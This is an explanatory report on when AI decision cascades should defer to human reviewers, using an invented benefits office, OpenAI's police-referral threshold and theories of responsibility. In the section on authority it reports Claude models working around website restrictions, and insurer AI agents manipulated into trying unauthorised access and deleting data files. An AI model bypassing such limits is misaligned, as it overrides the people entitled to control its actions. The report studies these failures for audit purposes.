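Neither experiment compared the effects on different groups, so the office would have to test them itself. It could repeat the earlier test, which hid half of the drafts from reviewers, but add a warning to the drafts it shows, and compare wrong refusals and wrong grants by group. It should look especially at correct drafts that propose a grant. If reviewers overturn 4% of these for group A and 12% for group B when the warning is present, and the gap in wrong refusals is much smaller among files whose drafts were hidden, the warning is costing group B money.

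## Testing whether the deferral rule reflects human values

Even if the hypothetical benefits office knew its exact error rates for every stage and group, it might still not know how much to spend on preventing one wrong refusal. That depends on what the office values, and "alignment with human values" is too vague for an auditor to test. Narrower questions are easier to answer: whose losses set the threshold, which cases go to a person regardless of the model's confidence, and whether the system stops when it lacks the authority to act, not only when it lacks knowledge.

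### The cost rule

Shaikh's threshold for escalating to a stronger model also works when the next decider is a reviewer. To see the value judgement in it, let m be the large model's chance of being wrong about an application, r the reviewer's chance of being wrong, k the cost of a review and H the harm of a wrong decision, the last two in euros. The expected loss is mH if the model decides and k + rH if the office defers, so the office should defer when

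$$mH > k + rH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > r + \frac{k}{H}$$

The office's reviewers are wrong 12% of the time, and a review costs 40 euros. If a wrong decision does 2,000 euros of harm, k/H is 2%, so the office should defer whenever the model's chance of error is above 14%. If the harm is 400 euros, k/H is 10% and the cut-off is 22%. For a calibrated model, these cut-offs correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.86 and 0.78.

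*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the special case in which the human's answer is correct by definition. The cut-off is then k/H. If an error causes 2,000 euros of harm, the office would defer every application with more than a 2% chance of error, including many on which its reviewers do worse than the model.

Suppose 2,000 applications a year fall between the 14% and 22% cut-offs, and the model's average chance of error on them is 18%. The model would get 360 of them wrong and reviewers 240. Reviewing all 2,000 applications costs 80,000 euros and prevents 120 errors, which is about 667 euros per error prevented. A manager who puts the harm of an error at 2,000 euros will think the review worthwhile, while one who puts it at 400 will think it wasteful. They can agree on every measurement in the audit and still want different thresholds, because they disagree about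 how bad a wrong decision is.

An auditor can also use the threshold to calculate the implied harm of a wrong decision. The large model's threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a 15% chance of error, three percentage points above the reviewers' rate. Dividing 40 euros by 3% gives an implied harm of about 1,333 euros. If nobody at the office has discussed the harm of a wrong decision, they have adopted this figure without knowing it.

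The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the scores shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. The office's large model is underconfident, and would be wrong on only 8% of the applications just below 0.85. Reviewers are wrong on 12%, and the cut-off never falls below the reviewer's error rate, however grave the harm, so no value of H can justify reviewing those applications.

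### Whose losses count

A single figure for harm doesn't distinguish a wrong refusal from a wrong grant. A wrong refusal may cause a family to miss its rent, while a wrong grant costs public money and may also hurt the applicant if the office later demands repayment. The office could reasonably set the harm at 2,000 euros for a wrong refusal and 400 euros for a wrong grant, and so defer proposed refusals above 14% and proposed grants above 22%.

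The office pays for the review, while the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal. Suppose the office counted only its own losses. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals and an appeal costs the office 300 euros, a wrong refusal costs it 30 euros on average. The cut-off would then be 145%, higher than any possible probability of error, so the office would never pay for a reviewer to check a refusal.

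Counting the applicant's losses doesn't always lead to more reviews. If a review takes 14 extra days and each day costs the applicant 5 euros, the full cost of a review is 110 euros, and the cut-off for a 2,000-euro harm rises from 14% to 17.5%.

Software suppliers may leave these figures to their customers. Chandrasekaran, whose model can answer "yes", "no" or "to be decided", does not estimate how serious each kind of error is and expects each customer to judge this and set thresholds accordingly. This is sensible because a supplier can't know how a missed payment affects a particular office's applicants. But a customer who keeps the thresholds from a supplier's demonstration hasn't made that judgment.

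In the routing research that Moslem and Kelleher survey, "human preference-aligned" describes routers trained on people's choices between two models' answers. Those choices show which answers people like, but not when people think a human should decide. A product description that uses the phrase therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested whether the deferral rule reflects human values.

### Where the figure can come from

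The office could ask applicants to choose between an answer tomorrow with an 18% chance of error and an answer in fifteen days with a 12% chance. Their choices would show how they trade accuracy against delay. Asking how much they would pay to avoid a wrong refusal is worse, because people with little money can offer little, so the survey would understate the harm to those it hurts most. Any survey may also miss people who gave up on their claims, and answers may change if the form says "82% correct" instead of "18% wrong".

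An expert panel could include debt advisers, social workers and doctors, who know what tends to follow a wrong refusal, such as arrears, an eviction notice or skipped medication. They can estimate these losses better than most applicants can. But they don't bear the losses themselves, and the office usually picks the panel.

A parliament or city council has the best claim to weigh applicants' losses against taxpayers' money, since it answers to both groups. But it is slow, may prefer a phrase like "fair and timely decisions" to a numerical weight, and may give little weight to applicants whom most voters dislike.

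These methods work better together. Experts can describe the consequences, applicants can say how much each one matters to them, and the council can approve the resulting figure in public. A rough figure is often enough. Raising the harm figure from 1,000 to 2,000 euros moves the cut-off only from 16% to 14%, so the council doesn't need to settle on an exact amount in that range. Raising it from 200 to 400 euros moves the cut-off from 32% to 22%, so the choice of figure matters more for small harms.

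### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI's rule for reporting ChatGPT users to the police is a deferral rule with much higher stakes. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag an account and trained staff read the conversation in context. The staff pass a limited number of cases on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

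In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose owner later carried out a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, and then herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account after human review. It had not told the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not telling the police, and that the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

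Some of the facts are in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). If so, changing the written threshold would not be enough, because someone overruled the people applying it. An auditor would need OpenAI's internal records to check this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to hand over documents about the shooting, but it is contesting the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

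O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may plan violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat, and that the company would now report the same account. If that is right, the choice of criteria determined whether the police heard about the account. It is unknown whether the police would have prevented the shooting, so it is uncertain whether this was a missed deferral in the strict sense.

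The outcome also doesn't prove that the old criteria were wrong, since anyone can write a rule that catches a case they already know about. The new rule must also be judged by how many other people it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looser criteria add 1,000 reports, that one of the reported users would otherwise kill eight people, and that the police would stop that user half the time. The change would save four lives on average and send the police to the homes of 999 people who would have hurt nobody. Most people would probably accept some trade-off of this kind, but they would disagree about how many needless police visits are acceptable for each life saved, and a classifier can't decide that for them.

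Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, shows how little outsiders know about the actual rate. OpenAI gave the total and said that the reports were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many reports led to charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. One of the two news stories it linked to in support concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on only the farmer's messages. If so, investigators had to judge the conversation without ChatGPT's replies.

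OpenAI drew on experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria, and its April post also mentions civil liberties experts. These experts can identify signs that tend to precede violence, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to save a life. O'Leary promised to work on the criteria with the Canadian government, which would at least involve people whom voters can remove. The company has also promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. An auditor would need that report to include the number of accounts at each stage and the results of re-examining a random sample of the accounts OpenAI did not report.

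### When the provider's cheapest rule fails the user

A provider may choose a deferral rule to save itself money. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this as a game between a subscriber and a provider with two models, a standard one and a slower reasoning model. The provider first decides which model gets the subscriber's task and how likely it is to escalate if the standard model fails. The subscriber then decides whether to try again after a failure or give up. Each try uses the provider's computing power and the subscriber's time, and the provider loses some future business when a subscriber gives up.

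If both models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The company then prefers the model with the lower computing cost per success, and the user prefers the one with the shorter delay per success. These can be different models, as in this invented example, in which a finished task is worth one euro to the user:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per try | 40% | 80% |
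| Company's cost per try | 10 cents | 30 cents |
| User's cost of waiting per try | 10 cents | 12 cents |
| Company's cost per success | 25 cents | 37.5 cents |
| User's cost of waiting per success | 25 cents | 15 cents |

The company sends every task to the standard model and saves 12.5 cents per task, while the user loses 10 cents' worth of time. Escalating after a failure would help the user, but the company has no reason to do it. In most of the situations Mahmood analyses, the company's best policy is to pick one model and never escalate.

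Mahmood also proves that a company may gain by deliberately slowing its models down when an abandoned task costs it less than a completed one. Suppose an abandoned task costs the company 10 cents in future business. If it makes each try so slow that the user gives up after one failure, its average cost per task falls from 25 cents to 16, which is 10 cents for the single try plus a 60% chance of losing another 10. Mahmood's remedies include letting users choose the model.

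The analysis is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know the routing policy and that each try has the same chance of success. Neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. But the incentive could be stronger in a benefits office than in a subscription business, because applicants can't take their claims elsewhere and the office saves money when they give up. An auditor should therefore check whether more applicants withdraw when the reviewers' queue is long, and have experts decide a sample of the withdrawn claims. If most were valid, the delay is saving the office money it owes applicants.

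The purchase contract needs a similar check. A provider paid for each automatic decision earns more when the threshold is lower, so the office should set the threshold itself and require its own approval for any change.

### Decisions reserved for a person

Some people hold that certain decisions need a human, however accurate the software is. Stopping a family's only income is a plausible example. Someone facing this loss may have an explanation that the form had no box for, and wants to give it to a person who can understand what the loss means, bend a rule that fits the case badly, and answer for the result. Software doesn't provide this, even when it correctly stops the payment. On this view, the applicant is owed a hearing, just as a defendant is even when the evidence is overwhelming.

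The cost rule can't produce a right to a human decision, because it never sends a case to a reviewer who is more likely than the model to get it wrong. The office would have to add the right as a separate rule and accept the extra errors. Suppose the model proposes to stop 1,000 payments a year and would be wrong in 50 cases, while reviewers deciding the same cases would be wrong in 120. Guaranteeing a human decision would then add 70 errors a year. The people affected by those errors are wronged too, and a family that loses its income by mistake has a stronger complaint than one that a machine treated correctly. The case for the right is weaker still if reviewers spend four minutes on a file and never speak to the applicant, because then nobody gets the hearing that was supposed to justify the errors.

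This reply is convincing on factual questions, such as whether an income is over the limit, but less so on whether hardship is "exceptional" in the legal sense. Reasonable experts will disagree about that, so the model's 5% error rate partly measures how often it disagrees with one particular panel.

The office could also tell applicants both error rates and let them choose. If 100 of the 1,000 ask for a person, the expected number of extra errors falls from 70 to about 7, and those who care most about being heard still get a hearing. But people who struggle to read the letter are the least likely to ask, and some of them may have the most to explain.

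### Stopping for lack of authority

A confidence score doesn't show whether the system is allowed to act on its answer. The small model may report 99% confidence that a claimant has moved in with a partner and still have no authority to stop the payment.

Some products now let users set an agent's authority. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that work continuously across a user's apps. Users define what the agents may do on their own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before an agent acts. This puts the user's values directly into the deferral rule, but only for situations the user anticipated.

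Agents don't always respect such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In some, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier that year. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The report gives examples, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

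A higher confidence threshold might not have prevented these actions, because an agent can be quite sure that a way around a restriction will work. Their low impact doesn't excuse them either, because the agent had no permission to take them. It is safer to enforce the limit outside the model. In the benefits office, the payment software could reject and log any stop-payment order that a reviewer hasn't approved. The auditor should count the rejected attempts as well as the successful ones, because the rejected ones show what the system would do if the block failed.

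An auditor can test a reserved category with a simple procedure, which is to run 300 test files through the cascade. Each file contains a proposed decision that only a person may make, with evidence strong enough to give the model high confidence. Every file should reach a reviewer. If all 300 do, the true failure rate on files like these is probably below 1%. Even one failure means the reservation doesn't work as written, whatever the overall accuracy.

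### Whether language models escalate when they should

An agent built on a language model may have no numerical threshold to inspect, because the agent chooses whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds implicit in such choices. They gave eight models records of real human decisions, including loan approvals, hotel bookings and the labelling of toxic comments. Each model predicted the human's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers also told each model how accurate a simple rule was on cases of that kind, so that they could find the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

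This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. Under the researchers' cost rule, the first model acts as if an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and the second as if it is eleven times as bad. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. The larger model was more cautious than the smaller one in some families and less cautious in others. An office that replaces one model with another can therefore change how it weighs errors against escalations, even if it keeps the same settings.

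Some models made better choices when told how much worse an error is than an escalation. If an error is four times as bad, a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the right choice in 62% of cases without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length before choosing. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both the information and more reasoning.

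Further training brought Qwen3.5-9B to 100%, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out. But the researchers had trained it to read the accuracy from the hint and multiply, and without the hint it fell to about 84%. An agent in an office would rarely have such a hint. The models were mostly small and well behind the best of December 2026, so the exact thresholds matter less than how widely they varied.

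*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents notice and ask when details they need to complete a task have been removed. The agents almost always failed without the missing details, so asking was necessary. The score penalised needless questions as well as failures to ask, because using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. None of the leading models tested in early 2026 judged well when to ask, and they failed in different ways. Training on the score improved a mid-sized model, which suggests that developers can teach this judgement.

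In both studies, the researchers defined when an agent should ask, either from a chosen cost ratio or from the details they had removed. The office has to ask people directly to find out when they think an agent should ask. It could show 200 randomly chosen applications to a panel that includes former applicants and reviewers, without revealing which ones the cascade deferred, and ask whether a person should decide each one.

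Suppose the panel wants a person to review 50 of the 200 cases. The cascade deferred 20 cases, and only 15 of those were among the panel's 50. It therefore decided 35 cases alone that the panel wanted a person to review. If 28 of those 35 are renewals in which the model confidently proposed to end a payment, raising the threshold would catch few of them. The office would need a rule that sends every such proposal to a reviewer, and enough reviewers to read them.

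## Who should answer for a deferral error: the main positions

After an audit finds a deferral error, someone has to explain it to the applicant and someone has to bear the loss. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and regulators disagree about who should do each. Three cases from the invented benefits office illustrate the disagreement.

Nadia's claim is a missed deferral. She is self-employed, and the small model refuses her claim with 0.93 confidence, so it gets no further review. The large model would have granted it. The provider's own tests had shown that the small model is overconfident about self-employed applicants, but the provider did not include this in its manual.

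Tom's case is a needless deferral. The large model drafts a grant with a confidence of 0.84, just under its threshold of 0.85. A reviewer approves the same grant fifteen days later, after Tom has paid a late fee on his rent. The office's last audit had found that the model makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers on cases just below the threshold, but the managers did not change it.

Ruth's housing claim, application 48213 in the sample record, is a case of handover failure. Reviewer R-17 followed the large model's incorrect draft refusal. The office had designed the review screen, which left out Ruth's bank statements. She won her appeal eight weeks later.

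### Four things called responsibility

Asking who is responsible for Ruth's refusal could mean asking who caused it, who deserves blame for it, who owes her an explanation, or who should compensate her for eight weeks without benefit. H. L. A. Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) is the classic attempt to separate such meanings, though its list differs slightly.

Something caused the refusal if the refusal would not have happened without it. By this test, the large model's draft, R-17's decision and the design of the screen were probably all causes. But a person deserves blame only if they knew or should have known about the risk and could reasonably have acted differently. R-17 could have asked for the bank statements, but may not have known that Ruth had sent any. On most views, the model can't deserve blame because it doesn't understand what it did.

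The office owes Ruth an explanation because it made a decision about her and holds the records, even if nobody there did anything wrong. Payment is the easiest of the four to transfer. An insurer can pay for a loss it did nothing to cause, and the office and the provider can agree in advance who will cover which errors, but no contract can transfer blame. Unlike shares of a payment, shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. If two managers ignore the same warning, each may be fully to blame.

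Four parties could therefore be responsible for Ruth's refusal, each in a different sense. R-17 helped cause it, the manager who approved the screen deserves most of the blame, the office must explain it, and the office's insurer pays.

### The reviewer as final decider

The best argument for holding reviewers responsible is that they have the last chance to prevent the harm and the authority to do so. R-17 could have declined to sign the refusal until they had seen evidence of Ruth's income. Doctors and judges answer for what they sign, even when others prepared the papers. If signing carried no responsibility, the review would have no clear purpose, and reviewers would have less reason to open the file.

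Reviewers often have less authority than their job description suggests. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, objects that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. McClune adds that many companies give the role to someone they already employed, or to senior staff they had let go and then rehired as contractors. In the benefits office, a reviewer who requested missing documents for every doubtful file would soon fall behind the other reviewers.

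Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. The autopilot was right to hand over to the pilots, but the handover failed because years of automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

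Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but operators can still be at fault. A reviewer who approves 200 drafts without opening a file deserves some blame. The final-decider view has a larger gap, because it can cover at most the 10,000 applications a year that reach a reviewer, and Nadia's never reached one.

### The deployer

The office chose both thresholds, hired the reviewers and designed their screen. If a human review costs 40 euros, the office saves up to 3.6 million euros a year, before the cost of the software, by leaving 90,000 applications to the models. It seems unfair for the office to keep those savings while applicants bear most of the harm from the 2,400 wrong automatic decisions. The office is also the only party that can follow a case from application to appeal.

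Financial regulators have made a related argument. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to rely on a human in the loop. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by one of the Bank's deputy governors, called it unrealistic to expect a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does. If accountability depended on that human, no one would be accountable for what the agent did without one. Holding the firm accountable avoids this problem. On this view, Nadia can hold the office to account even though no person there saw her claim.

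The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, recommends clear responsibilities throughout a firm, overseen by the board and senior management. It separately recommends human oversight, to an extent that depends on the risk. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version of the report, from October, describes a life insurer whose tests showed that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to access. One agent tried to delete data files. A person who checked only the agents' finished answers might not have noticed.

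Industry members had raised similar doubts in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). One suggested that it may become necessary to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. The FSB's practices are voluntary, and Breeden treated liability for an agent's mistaken payments as an open issue. The regulators' argument is therefore clearer about who must answer to them than about who finally pays for an error.

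It also needs adjusting for a public body. A bank's losses fall on its owners, but a benefits office pays compensation from public money, which may hurt taxpayers more than the manager who chose the threshold. That is a reason to name responsible managers as well. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the public and regulators are likely to hold both firms and the relevant senior managers responsible for the AI they use.

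Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, objects that accountability becomes hollow once an organisation delegates its decisions. The people still nominally responsible can describe what the system did, but they can't answer for it, because they never weighed the choice themselves. Shabad's test is whether a senior leader could defend the reasoning behind a significant decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents, so audit trails don't help anyone pass it.

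This test is too strict for individual claims, since an officer who had decided Nadia's claim by hand wouldn't remember it three years later either. It is a good test for the choice of threshold, which affects thousands of people and which a manager can understand. The office would fail it, because its threshold of 0.85 implies that a wrong decision does about 1,333 euros of harm, and nobody there ever discussed that figure.

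### The provider

A provider knows things about its scores that a customer may be unable to discover. It can also correct a fault once for every office that uses the model. In Nadia's case, the provider had the test results and did not disclose them. If the model is right on only 80% of applications like hers, a calibrated score would have been about 0.80, and the deferral rule would have passed her claim to the large model.

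Providers may not see deferral errors as their responsibility. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) draw on ethics consultations that one of them held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Several times, people at these companies said that a given problem would be human error and therefore not their responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues warn that neither side may then take responsibility, because developers rely on users to catch mistakes and users rely on the machine not to make them.

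The main objection to holding the provider responsible for every error is that a wrong answer isn't necessarily a defect. If a confidence of 0.93 is well calibrated, seven in every hundred such decisions will be wrong, and the office accepted those errors when it set the threshold at 0.90. The provider doesn't choose the threshold, employ the reviewers or know how a refusal would affect a particular family. If it had to pay for every error, it might insist on thresholds so high that the reviewers couldn't keep up with the cases sent to them.

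### Many hands and shared responsibility

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described how responsibility gets lost when many people contribute to a computer system. She took the term "problem of many hands" from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who used it for decisions in government. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software faults, missing safety hardware, poor testing and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed, and no single person made all of those mistakes.

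The benefits office has many hands too. One team trained the small model, another wrote the manual, a manager set the thresholds, a designer laid out the screen and someone else decided how many reviewers to hire. Each can truthfully say that the harm also depended on what the others did. Nissenbaum treated many hands as an obstacle to finding the accountable people, not as proof that nobody is accountable. The other obstacles she named were accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

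Shared responsibility is the natural response. The best argument for it is that each party could have prevented the harm, and one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. If the manual had contained a warning, or if the office had itself tested the scores of self-employed applicants, someone might have caught Nadia's error.

When people share responsibility, each may leave the problem to someone else, as the teams of AI agents did when each agent kept to its own part of the job. Giving one person responsibility for the whole cascade and permission to change any part of it worked best for those teams and should help an office too. The others would still keep their own duties. Sharing responsibility also doesn't settle how much of the loss each party pays, even if all are equally to blame.

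### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A learning machine's rules come from its training and experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do. Since society is unlikely to give up such machines, it faces a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

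The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, such as a cascade that adjusts its own thresholds on deferred cases. The office's models stay the same between updates, so their error rate is predictable even though their individual mistakes are not. Nobody could have foreseen that the small model would refuse Nadia in particular, but managers can learn from an audit to expect about 1,400 wrong decisions from it a year. People also control whether to use an unpredictable machine.

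Daniel Tigard replies differently in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding reasons and imposing penalties, and that some of these remain possible when nobody had full control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that there are several gaps with different causes, so closing one may leave another open. For example, a public body could compensate every victim and still be unable to explain its decisions.

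John Danaher accepts the responsibility gap and sees some good in it. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some decisions leave people guilty of a wrong whatever they choose, and that passing such decisions to a machine can spare them that burden. This might comfort an official who has to decide which of two families gets an emergency flat. The argument hardly applies to routine benefit claims, which usually have a right answer.

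Matthias is most convincing about blame. If Nadia's score of 0.93 had been well calibrated, the office had chosen its threshold carefully, and hers had been one of the seven errors expected in every hundred such cases, then perhaps nobody would deserve blame. But the office would still owe her an explanation and the benefit it withheld, because neither obligation depends on anyone having done wrong.

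### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent such gaps by setting conditions that a system should meet beforehand. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives it two parts:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
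- **Tracing.** It should be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human to see every case, so a cascade with 90% coverage could meet both. A human signature doesn't guarantee that either is met. The office's handling of Ruth's claim fails tracking because the bank statements were relevant but could not influence R-17's decision. It also fails tracing if nobody who approved the screen understood what reviewers needed to see.

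A critic can ask whose reasons the system should track, since the managers want to save money and Nadia wants a correct decision. A threshold of 0.90 may serve the managers' aim better than hers. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and there is no agreed standard for how much is enough. They are most useful before an error, for finding which person or fact is missing, but they don't determine how to divide the loss afterwards.

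### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi approached accidents as an economic problem in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim, after basic justice, is to minimise the total of two costs:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost of avoiding harm} + \text{cost of the harm that still occurs}$$

The law should therefore place losses on whichever party can reduce this total most cheaply, regardless of blame, because that party then has a reason to act.

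Suppose missing documents like Ruth's cause 100 wrong refusals a year, each doing 2,000 euros of harm. A better screen costs the office 20,000 euros once and prevents 80 of them, leaving 40,000 euros of harm, for a first-year total of 60,000 euros. Alternatively, reviewers could check all 10,000 files for missing documents. At five minutes a file and 40 euros an hour, this would cost about 33,000 euros a year. If it prevented 50 refusals, the total would be about 133,000 euros. Because the screen has the lower total and the office controls it, the office should bear the loss.

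The provider should probably answer for Nadia's error. A calibration test with 1,500 re-checked cases takes 500 hours and costs 20,000 euros. If ten offices use the model and each runs its own test, they would spend 200,000 euros to discover something the provider already knew. Avoiding Tom's error would save money. Lowering the large model's threshold to 0.80 would spare the office 1,500 reviews a year, worth 60,000 euros, and prevent a net 60 errors.

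The principle works only if losses reach the party that should bear them, but most wrongly refused applicants never appeal. It also implies that an error should be allowed to happen if avoiding it costs more than paying for it. Someone who thinks that a wrongful refusal violates a right won't accept this as a complete answer.

### A formal account of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues tried to make the discussion more exact with ideas from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute. They treat the human as an oracle, an outside source that a machine can consult during a computation. A question to the human counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change the possible results. This gives three kinds of involvement:

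- **Trivial monitoring.** The human can stop the machine but can't otherwise change its result.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine asks one real query at the end, and the human's answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction.** The machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and continues computing in between.

They combine these with five kinds of failure and apply them to the death of a pedestrian in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her. The same list fits Ruth's refusal:

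| Kind of failure | Uber test car | Ruth's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Software misclassified the pedestrian for 4.1 seconds | The draft was wrong |
| Process and workflow | The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact | R-17 spent four minutes on the 31st file of the day |
| Human–machine interface | The setup allowed the driver to watch a video | The screen omitted the bank statements |
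| Human | The driver was looking down | R-17 didn't ask for evidence |
| Outside circumstances | The law didn't hold the company accountable | None in the record |

The list helps an auditor look beyond "human error", but it doesn't identify who should answer for the error. The provider or the office could be responsible for an interface failure, depending on who designed the screen.

A cascade doesn't fit any single kind of involvement. If x is an application, its decision D(x) is

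$$D(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if a model is confident enough} \\ H(s(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where M is the model's answer, H is the reviewer's judgement and s(x) is what the screen shows of the application. The second line is an endpoint action, and it slips towards trivial monitoring if the reviewer always follows the draft. The first line has no human in it at all, and Chiodo and colleagues leave such setups out of their analysis. An auditor therefore has to classify each decision separately, and for 90,000 of the office's decisions the account has nothing to add.

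### Does explaining a decision make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for a failure. An involved interaction is easier to explain because each extra question to the human reveals something about what the machine is doing. But the human and the machine also influence each other repeatedly, which makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure. An endpoint action is harder to explain, but it is clear what the human did. They argue for this trade-off informally and don't derive it from their formal definitions.

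The trade-off doesn't hold for the routing of a cascade. The record shows whether the small model, the large model or a reviewer settled each of the 100,000 applications. Adding scores, thresholds and the contents of the screen to the record explains more and makes responsibility easier to assign. In Ruth's case, the entry for what the reviewer saw shifted suspicion from R-17 to the screen. Keeping better records doesn't send more questions to the human reviewer, so it doesn't make the process more complicated.

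Even extra questions don't necessarily make an error hard to trace. Suppose the office's software asked an officer three fixed yes-or-no questions before the model decided, such as whether an income figure was weekly. The machine in the formal account is deterministic, so an auditor could change one stored answer at a time and rerun the case to see which one mattered. That takes three reruns, or seven to try every other combination. With twenty fixed questions there are about a million combinations, but changing each answer once still takes only twenty reruns. Tracing the error is difficult in open-ended exchanges, where a different early answer would lead to questions that nobody answered.

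Chiodo and colleagues are too optimistic about endpoint actions, however, because even a single question to a human makes the human's contribution to an error hard to separate from the system's. The record proves that R-17 refused Ruth's claim, but it can't show whether R-17 would have done so without the draft. In the office's experiment with hidden drafts, reviewers decided 38% of files with wrong drafts incorrectly when they saw the draft and 22% when they didn't. So for a typical error made after seeing a wrong draft, there is about a 42% chance that the reviewer would have decided correctly without it ((38 − 22) / 38).

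When nobody can establish the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest dividing liability by each party's contribution to the risk, as English courts have done for workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. For Ruth's loss, this could assign 42% of the liability to whoever decided to show reviewers the drafts, if she is compared only with people whose draft was wrong. But correct drafts prevent errors, and over all deferred files the drafts raise the error rate only from 11.5% to 12%. Comparing Ruth with everyone whose file had a draft would therefore make that share about 4%. Both calculations are correct, and the method doesn't specify which comparison to use.

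### The same three errors under each position

| Position | Nadia: missed deferral | Tom: needless deferral | Ruth: handover failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer as final decider | Nobody | Nobody | R-17 |
| Deployer, including the regulators' argument | Office | Office | Office |
| Provider | Provider, for hiding the overconfidence | Provider, for underconfident scores | Provider, for the wrong draft |
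| Shared responsibility | Provider and office | Mainly the office | Office, R-17 and provider |
| Responsibility gap | No gap, since the provider knew | No gap, since the office knew | A gap for the draft at most |
| Meaningful human control | Provider staff who knew of the fault | Managers who had read the audit | Whoever approved the screen |
| Cheapest avoider | Provider | Office | Office |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Outside the account | No clear answer | Shared by contribution to risk |

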